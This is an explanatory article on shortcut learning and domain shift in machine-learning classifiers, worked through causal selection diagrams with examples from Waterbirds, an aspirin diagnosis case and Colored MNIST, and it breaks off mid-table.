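# Shortcut learning benchmarks read through selection diagrams: backgrounds, hospitals and subgroups

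## What is a shortcut, and how does a selection diagram represent one?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers on its training data by using a rule that stops working when conditions change. In a common example, an image classifier learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In nearly all of its training photographs, the waterbirds have water behind them and the landbirds have land. The classifier then labels a photograph of a waterbird standing on land "landbird" because it has learned to rely on the background.

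The rule "water behind it, so waterbird" is the shortcut, and the background is the cue. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that the intended task is about. Which feature is core depends on the task, not on the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that if the task were to sort the same bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction.

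Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to discourage such a rule. It minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. A few unusual photographs barely change that average. Seeing the damage requires splitting the examples into groups, each with one label and one value of the cue: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land, and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest test accuracy on any of these groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds benchmark by combining bird photographs with land and water backgrounds. They measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy after ordinary training.

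Researchers were still reporting worst-group accuracy in late 2025, but it misses changes within groups because it treats each group's contents as fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of an earlier method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%. On the original data, PDE had scored slightly better than the paper's own method.

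*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definition of a shortcut: a rule that works on the training data and on fresh test data from the same source, but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. The intended rule keeps working on such data, while a rule that fits only the training data has memorised it. In the paper's toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when location no longer predicted shape, because it had learned the location and not the shape.

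Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favours one of these rules over the others, so we need knowledge from outside the data that location will change and shape will not. A selection diagram records that knowledge.

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera location. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts between real domains, such as wildlife cameras, hospitals and regions in satellite images. On all ten, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted test data than on test data like the training set.

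Koh and colleagues treat the training data as a weighted mixture of domains, and the weights can change in two ways. In domain generalisation, the test domains had no weight in training. For example, a model learns from some wildlife cameras and is tested on others. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appeared in training, and only the proportions change. Waterbirds is a subpopulation shift if its four groups are treated as domains, since all of them occur in training, though unevenly. A model can learn something from a rare group, but its performance on an unseen camera depends on that camera resembling the ones in training. Some problems combine both shifts. In the WILDS satellite dataset, for example, the test years are new but the regions also appear in training.

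### Causal graphs and d-separation

A structural causal model assigns each variable a function that computes its value from its direct causes and some noise. For the bird photographs, one such function would be image = f(bird, background, noise), where the noise covers lighting, focus and whatever else the model leaves out. The function together with its noise is the variable's mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph, which may not contain loops. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test for an arrow by asking whether forcing A to take different values changes the likelihood of B while everything else is held fixed. If it does, A is a direct cause of B.

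The joint distribution of all the variables then splits into one factor for each:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | causes of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | causes of Vₙ)

The theory treats these factors as separate mechanisms, so one can change while the others stay the same. Selection diagrams rely on this assumption.

Statistical association can pass along a path in the graph both with and against the arrows. Whether it does depends on the junctions along the path, which are of three kinds.

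- **Chain, A → B → C.** A camera's location determines the vegetation in the frame, and the vegetation determines how green the pixels are; for someone who already knows the vegetation, the location adds nothing about the greenness.
- **Fork, A ← B → C.** The time of day affects both the brightness of a photograph and which animals walk past, so dark images go with nocturnal animals, but among photographs from the same hour that link disappears.
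- **Collider, A → B ← C.** The bird and the background both shape the image, and even if they are unrelated in the world, they become related once the image is known: if the brown smudge is not reeds, it is more likely to be a bittern.

Colliders confuse people because knowing the middle variable creates a connection between the other two, whereas in a chain or a fork it removes one. This matters for classifiers because they always observe the image, which can be the middle variable of a collider.

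*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the rule for whole graphs, called d-separation. A set Z of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution the graph can generate. If a path remains open, we should expect the variables to be dependent given Z, though particular parameter values can cancel the dependence.

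### Selection diagrams

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in 2011 to help determine when an experimental result from one population can be applied to another. For example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles might measure a treatment's effect in every age group, and researchers might want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the cities differ only in their age distributions, researchers can calculate this by weighting the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

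Now suppose that nobody recorded age, only language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. Suppose also that the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how early people pick up language skills. The average effect from Los Angeles then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would be a mistake. The recorded data can be the same in both stories, so, as with the stars and moons, we can't tell from the data alone which rule to carry over.

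A selection diagram is the causal graph shared by two domains, with added nodes that mark where the domains might differ. Each variable whose function or noise distribution might differ gets a selection node S with an arrow into it. Pearl and Bareinboim draw these nodes as squares because they are not ordinary variables. Switching domains amounts to conditioning on a different value of S. In the age story S points into age, and in the language story it points into proficiency.

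An arrow from S to a variable means only that the mechanism generating that variable might differ between the two domains. Omitting the arrow makes the stronger claim that the mechanism is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) accordingly describes the diagram as a carrier of invariance claims. Someone unsure about every mechanism can draw an arrow from S to every variable, but then nothing learned in one domain supports any conclusion about the other.

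The claims come from knowledge of the subject, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram demands more of this knowledge than an ordinary causal graph does. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, objected that the 2011 version cannot express every kind of invariance. It is useful to know, for instance, that the function inside a mechanism stays the same while only the noise changes, but the diagram uses the same S arrow for a change in either.

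### A generic diagram and the test for direct transfer

A small selection diagram is enough to start representing a shortcut in an image classifier. In the diagram, Y is the label, C is the cue, F is the core feature and X is the image.

```
  [S] ───► C ◄─── Y
           │      │
           ▼      ▼
           X ◄─── F
```

For the birds, Y is the kind of bird, F is what the bird looks like and C is the background. An arrow runs from Y to C because waterbirds tend to be near water. S points into C because that tendency may be strong in one collection of photographs and absent in another. The link between Y and C is therefore a spurious path, which ties the cue to the label through a mechanism that may change. Drawing no arrow from S to Y, F or X means assuming that waterbirds are equally common in both domains, that they look the same in both, and that the cameras work the same way. Each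 of these assumptions is open to dispute in some real dataset.

This graph is an interpretation, not a figure from the benchmark literature. But *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) splits medical images in much the same way, into features that the disease causes and features that reveal which group the patient belongs to.

The test for direct transfer goes like this: a prediction P(Y | Z), made from some set of inputs Z, carries over unchanged if Z d-separates Y from S. The proof takes one line. The prediction in the new domain is P(Y | Z, S = s*), where s* is the new domain's value of S, and if Y is independent of S given Z, then S can simply go, which leaves P(Y | Z). Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, put selection diagrams to work on prediction and call a predictor stable if it does not depend on S. (Pearl and Bareinboim's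 own version of the test concerns the effects of treatments, and it first removes all arrows into the treatment.)

In the diagram, if the input is the bird alone, Z = {F}, the path S → C ← Y is closed because C is a collider and neither C nor its descendant X is in Z. The longer path through X is also closed, so P(Y | F) transfers. If the classifier also uses the background, Z = {F, C}, conditioning on the collider opens S → C ← Y, and the prediction no longer transfers. The background therefore improves the prediction in the training environment but makes it unreliable in others. Predictions from the raw image X also fail to transfer, because conditioning on a descendant of C opens the same path.

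The effect can be large. Suppose that the two kinds of bird are equally common, and that 90% of the waterbirds in the training photographs are on water and 90% of the landbirds are on land. A new photograph shows a half-hidden bird on land. The visible part of its shape is four times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, but a land background is nine times as likely for a landbird. In the training domain, the odds of a waterbird are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so "landbird" is the best answer. In a domain where the background is unrelated to the kind of bird, the same photograph gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A classifier that still gives 31% in this second domain was trained correctly, but its probability is right only for the training domain.

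Direct transfer is the simplest case of a larger theory, which also covers conclusions that must be adjusted for the new domain. For treatment effects, that theory is complete: given a diagram, it either gives a formula for the new domain or proves that none exists. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) note that the theory doesn't help when no formula exists or when there are no data from the new domain, and they propose certified intervals for both situations. The second situation arises when a classifier is about to be used in a hospital from which no data have been collected. A similar lack of data is why Subbaswamy and colleagues consider only predictors that need no adjustment.

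### Does the label cause the image?

In the generic diagram, the arrows run from the label towards the image, so the task is anticausal, meaning that the model has to infer a cause from its effect. In a causal task, the label is the effect of the input. Schölkopf and colleagues introduced this distinction. Their example of an anticausal task is reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

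It is not always obvious whether a task is causal or anticausal. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. A radiologist's hand-drawn outline of a tumour would change with the pixels, so predicting it is causal, whereas a laboratory result would stay the same, so predicting it is anticausal. The same skin photographs can be used for both kinds of task, since predicting what a biopsy found is anticausal but predicting whether a dermatologist wrote "suspicious" after looking at them is causal.

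In a causal task where only the supply of images changes, the diagram is S → X → Y, which passes the transfer test because the image blocks the path from S to Y. P(Y | X) therefore holds in the new domain, though a model that saw few images of the new sort may still approximate it badly. If the label instead produces the image and becomes more or less common, S points directly at Y, and no choice of inputs can separate them. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X) contains the frequency of the label. If the way the label produces the image changes, the diagram is S → X ← Y, and conditioning on the image opens the path between S and Y because the image is a collider.

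Even the waterbird example can be represented by two different graphs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives a causal graph of it, without selection nodes, in which the bird's characteristics cause both its surroundings and its label. If we add a selection node S pointing into the background, the bird's characteristics are the middle of a fork and block the path from S to the label, even when the background is among the inputs. A perfect classifier with a clear view of the bird would then have no use for the background, and only an imperfect one would rely on it. In the generic diagram, a perfect classifier relies on the background too, as in the example of the half-hidden bird. Jones and colleagues use "dataset bias" for what even a perfect model would pick up from its training data, and "algorithmic bias" for the error of an imperfect model. The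 two biases need different repairs, but we can't tell which graph is right from the photographs alone, without knowing how the labels were produced.

### The other node called S

The medical literature is inconsistent in its notation for selection nodes. Jones and colleagues also have a "selection node S" in their diagrams, but theirs is a sampling node, which records whether a case got into the dataset. The two can be distinguished by their arrows. A selection node sends arrows into the mechanisms that may differ between domains, while a sampling node receives arrows from whatever influenced the choice of cases. Castro and colleagues avoid the clash by writing D for the domain and keeping S for sampling. Both kinds of node can appear in one diagram, as *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* notes. Pearl and Bareinboim leave sampling bias aside in *External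 Validity*, where a footnote treats it as a separate problem.

A dataset holds only the cases that were selected for it, so every analysis of it conditions on the sampling node. Castro and colleagues describe the consequences. If selection depended on the image alone, for example because someone removed the blurred scans, P(Y | X) is still correct, although the model is trained on an unrepresentative set of images. If selection depended on the label alone, P(X | Y) is still correct, but the class proportions are not. Selection that depended on both is worse, because the sampling node is then a collider, and conditioning on it creates an association between image and label that does not exist outside the dataset.

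The survey's example of a cue that comes from sampling is a photographer's signature that appears on a collection's waterbird pictures but on none of its landbird pictures. Nothing in nature links signatures to waterbirds. But waterbirds do live near water, so a water background would still be a cue in a random sample of bird photographs.

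## When can a prediction be carried to a new domain?

In the bird diagram, leaving the background out of the inputs makes the prediction stable, and the bird's appearance still carries most of the useful information. In some other diagrams, every helpful input opens a path to the selection node, so a model restricted to the safe inputs has no useful information. Subbaswamy and colleagues start from such a case. They keep the unstable input but use only part of the information in it.

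### The aspirin example

The task is to diagnose lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, which is why doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the dataset has no record of who smokes. How often smokers get aspirin depends on the hospital, so the selection node points into A. The diagram is the paper's own:

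```
  T ◄─── K ───► A ◄─── [S]
  │             │
  └────► C ◄────┘
```

One response is feature selection, which the paper calls graph pruning. The model is trained only on a set of inputs that d-separates T from S. Aspirin can't be in that set because it is a collider on the path T ← K → A ← S, so conditioning on it opens the path. Chest pain can't be in the set either, because it is a descendant of aspirin, and conditioning on a collider's descendant also opens the path. (Using chest pain alone also opens S → A → C ← T.) Only the empty set remains, so the pruned model is P(T), the overall rate of cancer, and its prediction is the same for every patient.

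Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Half the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, or 25% of patients overall. In the source hospital, where the training data come from, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin. In the target hospital, where doctors will use the model, 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers take it. In both hospitals, among patients who take aspirin, 50% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain.

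A patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain is more likely to have cancer in the source hospital than in the target hospital. In the source, 17% of all patients take aspirin and have cancer, and 33% take aspirin and do not have cancer. Multiplying by the rates of chest pain in these two groups gives 8.5% and 3.3%, so the probability of cancer is 8.5/11.8, or 72%. In the target, the corresponding shares are 8% and 42%, which become 4% and 4.2% after multiplying, so the probability is 49%. A model fitted in the source uses aspirin as a sign that a patient smokes, but in the target it is a sign that the patient does not.

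### Graph surgery

Knowing that a patient takes aspirin gives some evidence about whether they smoke, but the strength of that evidence depends on local prescribing. It also changes how to interpret their chest pain, in a way that is the same everywhere. Graph surgery discards the evidence about smoking and keeps the information about how to interpret chest pain.

To derive the predictor, write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, summed over the unrecorded K:

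P(T, A, C) = Σ_K P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K) P(C | T, A)

The only factor with a selection node is P(A | K), the prescribing policy. Deleting it leaves

Σ_K P(K) P(T | K) P(C | T, A) = P(T) P(C | T, A)

and dividing by the total over "cancer" and "no cancer" turns this into a probability. Both remaining factors are the same in every hospital, and the source data are enough to estimate them. In causal notation the result is P(T | C, do(A)), where do(A) means that someone sets A from outside, which removes every arrow into A, including the one from S. Nobody really gives or withholds aspirin here. The calculation plugs in the patient's actual aspirin use and treats it as if it had been assigned without regard to smoking.

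For the patient above, the two products are 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so surgery gives 62.5%.

| Probability of cancer, given aspirin and chest pain | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 72% | 49% |
| P(T \| A, C) fitted in the source | 72% | 72% |
| Pruning, P(T) | 25% | 25% |
| Surgery | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Surgery gives a stable prediction, but not the optimal one in either hospital. Its prediction is about 10 points too low in the source and 14 points too high in the target, where the source model is 23 points too high. A doctor who relied on it and ordered a biopsy whenever the probability exceeded one half would still order one in the target hospital, where the true probability is just below one half. Recording whether patients smoke would help more than any of these methods. Smoking status blocks the path between T and S, so a model could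 then use all the variables. It would predict 77% for a smoker with these symptoms and 36% for a non-smoker, and both predictions would be correct in both hospitals.

The general method treats the recorded variables whose mechanisms may change as set from outside, then tries every subset of the other inputs. Unrecorded causes can make some of the resulting predictors impossible to calculate from the data, so the method uses the ID algorithm, a standard procedure from causal inference, to discard them. It keeps the remaining predictor with the lowest error on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this search finds a stable surgery predictor whenever one exists, and that every stable predictor available to pruning is also available to surgery.

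Surgery can even handle a selection node that points into T itself, where pruning always fails. If the link from smoking to cancer varied between hospitals, the method would also drop P(T | K) and keep only P(C | T, A). Among people on aspirin, chest pain is five times as likely with cancer as without it, so the same patient would be given an 83% chance of cancer. That figure is the same at every hospital, but using it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have lung cancer.

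Surgery is the best of the predictors that carry over without adjustment. For squared error, the paper also proves that, under certain conditions, surgery has the smallest possible worst-case error over all domains that fit the diagram. It is enough that surgery reduces to an ordinary prediction from a stable set of inputs, or that the final formula no longer contains the unstable variables. The aspirin predictor meets neither condition, since it is not an ordinary conditional probability and still contains A.

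### Surgery in experiments

The first of the 2019 experiments used data simulated from the aspirin diagram, with continuous variables and linear effects. It compared surgery with ordinary least-squares regression on all the inputs and with causal transfer learning, a pruning method that tests for stable sets of inputs by comparing domains. The other two methods were trained on ten domains with 1,000 examples each, while surgery used only one of the ten. Over 500 repetitions, each with 100 test domains, only surgery was consistently stable. Ordinary regression had lower error close to the training conditions but very high error far from them.

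Those test domains were extreme. The coefficient linking smoking to aspirin ranged from −100 to 100, whereas its training values came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The pruning results are perhaps more informative. The correct answer was to use no inputs, but causal transfer learning kept all of them in 70% of the runs, and in those runs it was identical to ordinary regression. Comparing ten domains was usually not enough to discover an instability that is visible in the diagram.

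The paper's real dataset was 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, with temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind as inputs. The task was to predict rentals in a season left out of the training data. Nobody knows the true diagram, so Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed one in which the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind change with the season. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight test cases. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, had the lowest error in the other five, including one tie. Surgery's worst result was an error of 54.8, against 47.7 for ordinary regression. Surgery's advantage in simulation therefore mostly disappears when someone has to guess the diagram and the shifts are moderate.

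### Why images are harder

Aspirin use is a column in a table, so a method can treat it differently from the other columns. A photograph has no separate columns for the bird and the background. A classifier that uses all the pixels conditions on a common effect of the bird's appearance F and the background C, which is why the raw image failed the transfer test. Pruning would require giving the model only F, but nobody recorded F, and the pixels that contain it also include the background.

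If someone has recorded the background of every training photograph, surgery on this diagram gives a predictor proportional to P(Y) P(X | Y, C). This predictor would give the half-hidden bird on land an 80% probability of being a waterbird, however often waterbirds stand on land in a given collection. But P(X | Y, C) is the probability of an entire image given its label and background, which is far harder to model than the probability of a label.

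Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) tried to get a stable predictor without any record of the background. They drew their own selection diagram, in which a person looks at the image and chooses the label, so the arrow runs from X to Y:

```
  [S] ───► X ───► Y
           ▲      ▲
           └─ U ──┘
```

U is the unrecorded concept, such as the features that make something a waterbird, which shapes both the image X and the labeller's decision Y. S points into X because how images combine birds and backgrounds may change between domains. X is a collider on the path S → X ← U → Y, so conditioning on it opens a path from S to Y, and P(Y | X) does not transfer. P(Y | do(X)) transfers because intervening on X removes the arrows into it from S and U. As with surgery, P(Y | do(X)) is a stable substitute for the target's own P(Y | X) and may differ from it.

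Unfortunately, pairs of images and labels do not determine P(Y | do(X)). Different causal models can produce the same pairs and disagree about this quantity, so Mao and colleagues add three assumptions:

- An image splits into low-level content W, such as patches of blue or feather texture, and causal factors Z, such as the shape of a waterbird, which the labeller uses. Z depends on W but has no hidden common cause with the label.
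- A neural network can compress the image into a representation R that loses nothing about Z.
- A second network, given R from one image and the pixels of another, predicts the label that the true labeller would choose for the Z of the first and the W of the second.

Under these assumptions,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) P(x′)

In practice, the method computes R for the test photograph, combines it with scrambled patches from 256 randomly chosen training images, and averages the predictions. The patches carry colour and texture but no overall shape. The small second network can get colour and texture from the patches during training, so it should need R only for shape. Averaging over random patches at test time then cancels the contribution of colour and texture.

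The third assumption depends heavily on that "should". The scheme also works only for shortcuts that survive scrambling. In the earlier toy example with stars and moons, the shortcut was the object's position. A bag of patches contains no positions, so the second network would presumably take that shortcut from R.

The results were good where the shortcut was a colour or a texture. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.0% with ordinary training to 77.9%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to train on the worst-performing group, reached 76.9%. Mao and colleagues also tested a version of Colored MNIST, a benchmark that tints handwritten digits so that colour is correlated with the label in training but not in testing. With ten classes, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 51.4% under the changed colours but fell from 99.5% to 82.9% under the original colours.

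A control experiment used the same trained network but replaced the averaging that the causal formula calls for with a single random image. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 71.6%, so about 20 of the 26 points gained came from how the network was built and trained, and about 6 came from the averaging.

On sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, the gains were mostly smaller. For networks trained without labels, they ranged from about half a point to two points. These tests had no separate validation set, so the reported figure is the best accuracy on the evaluation images, which tends to overstate how well a method performs.

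### Representations that transfer

Neural networks turn an image into a shorter list of numbers before they classify it, so we can ask whether predictions from those numbers carry over to a new domain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, call a representation R = φ(X) transportable if the source data and the selection diagram together determine P(Y | R) in the target domain. This is looser than the test for direct transfer because P(Y | R) may differ between the source and the target, as long as the target distribution can be calculated.

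Whether a prediction is transportable also depends on the exact formula for φ, even when P(Y | X) is the same in every domain. Suppose X consists of two yes/no features, and in every domain the label is positive 90% of the time when only the first is on and 20% of the time when only the second is on. If φ counts how many features are on, a count of 1 means a 55% chance of a positive label in a domain where the two cases are equally common, but close to 20% where the first case is rare. We cannot tell from the source data which value is right for the target, so the count is not transportable. A weighted sum with random weights is also a single number, but it is transportable because it almost surely has a different value for every combination of features, so X can be recovered from it.

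The graphical test works backwards from a value of R, which determines some features exactly, only constrains others, and leaves the rest free. The test conditions on the first group and adds a node to the selection diagram for the constraint on the second group. An existing transport algorithm then looks for a formula that uses only source distributions.

That formula can take different pieces from different domains. One worked example has four features, and the representation determines X₁ and X₃ but reveals only the ratio of X₂ to X₄. The mechanism of X₄ differs between the first source and the target, and the mechanism of X₂ differs between the second source and the target. The formula therefore takes the joint behaviour of Y and X₂ from the first source and the behaviour of X₄ from the second:

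P*(y, x₂, x₄ | x₁, x₃) = P¹(y, x₂ | x₁, x₃) · P²(x₄ | y, x₁, x₂, x₃)

The star marks the target, and the numbers mark the sources. Only X₁ is a causal feature in this example, so a common recommendation would be to use it alone. On simulated data, ordinary training on the pooled sources was barely better than guessing and did not improve with more data. A model using only X₁ did better, and the transport formula clearly beat both as the samples grew. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that non-causal features can be worth keeping if the diagram supplies a valid way to use them.

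When nobody can draw the diagram, the paper assumes that all the domains share one causal graph and that any mechanism that stayed the same across all the sources will stay the same in the target. Its example uses photographs of cats and dogs in a room, with spring and summer as the sources and autumn as the target. If the rule for switching on the lights was the same in spring and summer, it should hold in autumn too, but if it changed between them, it may change again in any way. This assumption is weaker than a full diagram, and under it the four-feature representation is no longer transportable. The usable representations are those for which P(Y | R) is the same in every source, a property that invariant risk minimisation is designed to approximate during training.

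In the bird diagram, a representation that recovered F and nothing about C would be transportable, but the theory is of little help in finding one for photographs. The test only evaluates a representation that someone has already proposed, and it uses a causal diagram over recorded features, which nobody has for pixels.

### Bounding the error when nothing transfers

Even when the target's error is impossible to calculate, the source data and the diagram may still limit how bad it can be. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, consider every collection of causal models that reproduces the source data and fits the selection diagram. Each collection includes a possible target domain. The largest error that a classifier h makes in any of these targets is a guaranteed upper bound:

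worst-case error(h) = max over compatible targets of P*(Y ≠ h(X))

With a few discrete variables, the classifier's maximum error can be found by listing the possible mechanisms. For example, if a yes/no variable Y depends on a yes/no variable X, there are four possible functions: always no, always yes, copy X, and reverse X. Any hidden influence on Y selects one of the four, so their probabilities fully describe the mechanism. For larger problems, the paper represents each mechanism with a neural network. Domains share the network for any mechanism that the diagram marks as common to them, and the source models must fit their data. Within those limits, an optimiser adjusts the target model to maximise the classifier's error.

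A simulated example shows why source accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in a new domain. Ten yes/no causes determine the label, except that a hidden disturbance flips it 20% of the time. A variable W reveals the disturbance almost perfectly in the sources, but its mechanism may change in the target. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the label and has a stable mechanism. The table gives the errors of three classifiers in the two sources and in one possible target.

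| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | One possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The bounds come from searching over all compatible targets. The classifier that uses W has a worst-case error of about 90%, well above the 49% found earlier. The other two classifiers' errors stay close to their source values in every compatible target. Again, the direct causes are not the best inputs, because the stable effect Z reflects the outcome of the disturbance and the causes do not.

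### Causal Robust Optimization

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), from the same paper, uses a search for the worst case to help train a better classifier. An adversary searches the compatible targets for one on which the current classifier does badly and generates data from it. A learner then retrains the classifier to minimise its highest error over all the datasets generated so far. These steps repeat until the adversary cannot find a target that is appreciably worse than those already collected. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case error that the diagram and the source data allow. In the simulated example, CRO produced a classifier that uses Z alone and has a worst-case error of 5%.

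Jalaldoust and colleagues also ran the game on the two-class version of Colored MNIST. The label is whether a digit is 5 or higher, and the makers of the benchmark flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that reads the digit perfectly is right only about 75% of the time. Each image is red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one source and 80% in the other, which makes it a better guide than shape in both. With F for the grey digit, C for the colour and X for the coloured image, the paper's selection diagram is:

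```
  F ───► Y ───► C ◄─── [S]
  │             │
  └────► X ◄────┘
```

The colour follows the flipped label, so it contains information about the flips that the digit's shape lacks. This is dataset bias, and neither a larger network nor more images from the same sources would remove it.

The game took three rounds. The adversary first faced a random classifier and produced a domain in which green almost always meant a high digit. The learner then relied on colour, so the adversary produced a second domain in which red meant a high digit. When the learner was trained on both datasets, colour no longer helped it predict the label, and it used shape instead. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the theoretical minimum. Worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, all above the 50% expected from random guessing.

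Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is lopsided because the other methods cannot use a selection diagram. CRO was given the colour of every training image and the information that colour might change. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the game reaches the optimum when the diagram is right. It gives little evidence of how CRO would perform in a hospital where nobody knows which property of the scans will change.

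### Representation transplants

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, published a version of CRO in May 2026 that needs no record of the cue. It assumes that a hidden variable U influences both the input and the label, that U's distribution varies between domains, and that the mechanism producing the label from X and U does not. The prediction then splits into two factors:

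P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u)

The paper's example is a panel of people answering moral questions, where U is a person's values. Certain questions attract certain kinds of people, so predicting an answer means guessing who is likely to have responded (abduction, in the paper's terms) and then working out what such a person would say (deduction). A new panel with different values changes the abduction but not the deduction.

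Source data reveal only the combined prediction. Many pairs of abduction and deduction produce the same combination but imply different outcomes with a new panel. The adversary searches for a pair that fits the sources but makes the current classifier fail in the target.

To make the search manageable, the method works on the list of numbers w that a neural network computes from the input. It assumes that a matrix A_s for each domain s turns w into scores for the values of U, and that one matrix D, shared by all domains, turns w into scores for the label. A "transplant" from domain s to domain s′ replaces w with

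w + L(A_s − A_s′)ᵀ w

where L is a matrix chosen so that A_sᵀL is the identity matrix for every domain and DᵀL = 0. Multiplying the new vector by A_s′ᵀ gives A_sᵀw, and multiplying it by Dᵀ gives Dᵀw. In other words, the transplanted vector has the same scores in the new domain as the original had in the old one. Both factors are then the same, and so is the prediction. The adversary can use this to turn source examples into labelled examples from an imagined target.

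The guarantee of the best worst-case error now requires stronger assumptions about the network. Both sets of scores must be linear in w, and every transplanted vector must correspond to some input that could occur in the other domain. The method can encourage the second condition between pairs of sources, but nobody can check it for an unseen target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that small violations cause only a proportionally small increase in the worst-case loss.

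On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, so that colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time, the new version reached 76.0% accuracy, which is about the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. The fourteen other methods in the comparison scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. The network's features came from ordinary training on the coloured digits, and the game retrained only the final layer, so the features must already have contained the shape of the digit. On the two domains where colour agreed with the label, the method scored 72.1% and 72.4%, about the same as most of the others.

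The 10% figures come from an older published table for DomainBed, a suite of tests for domain generalisation. They depend partly on the rule that each method's settings are chosen by accuracy on the training domains, which favours reliance on colour. In the 2025 paper, invariant risk minimisation got about 35% right even in its worst case, so its 10% here is not a fixed property of the method.

CRO's advantage mostly disappears on real images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and models are tested on a style left out of training. CRO averaged 84.6%, slightly below ordinary training at 85.5%, while the best method reached 86.3%. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, CRO had the best average at 69.3%, compared with 68.7% for the runner-up and 66.5% for ordinary training.

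Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that PACS violates the assumption of a fixed deduction, since the same outline may indicate one object in a sketch and another in a photograph. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They did check their assumptions on moral questions that a language model answered while playing people with different values. The assumptions held there largely by construction, and the paper states that this is not evidence about PACS or OfficeHome.

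A small amount of labelled data from the target can partly replace these assumptions. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) uses such data to select among predictors assembled from mechanisms learned in the source. In its simplest example, the label is X₁ − X₂ plus noise in the source and X₃ − X₂ plus noise in the target. No choice of inputs gives the label the same conditional distribution in both domains, but the subtraction carries over, and a few target examples can show which inputs to subtract.

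## Why does rebalancing the training data help on Waterbirds?

Unlike with most photographs, we know exactly how the label and the background came to be related in Waterbirds, because a script combined the birds and backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues began with a collection of bird photographs that includes a pixel-level outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The script cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a second collection, showing either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests).

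In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, and in the test set, half of each class is on land and half on water. The background there gives no information about the label. The training set has 4,795 images, the validation set 1,199 and the test set 5,794. The four training groups differ greatly in size:

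| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
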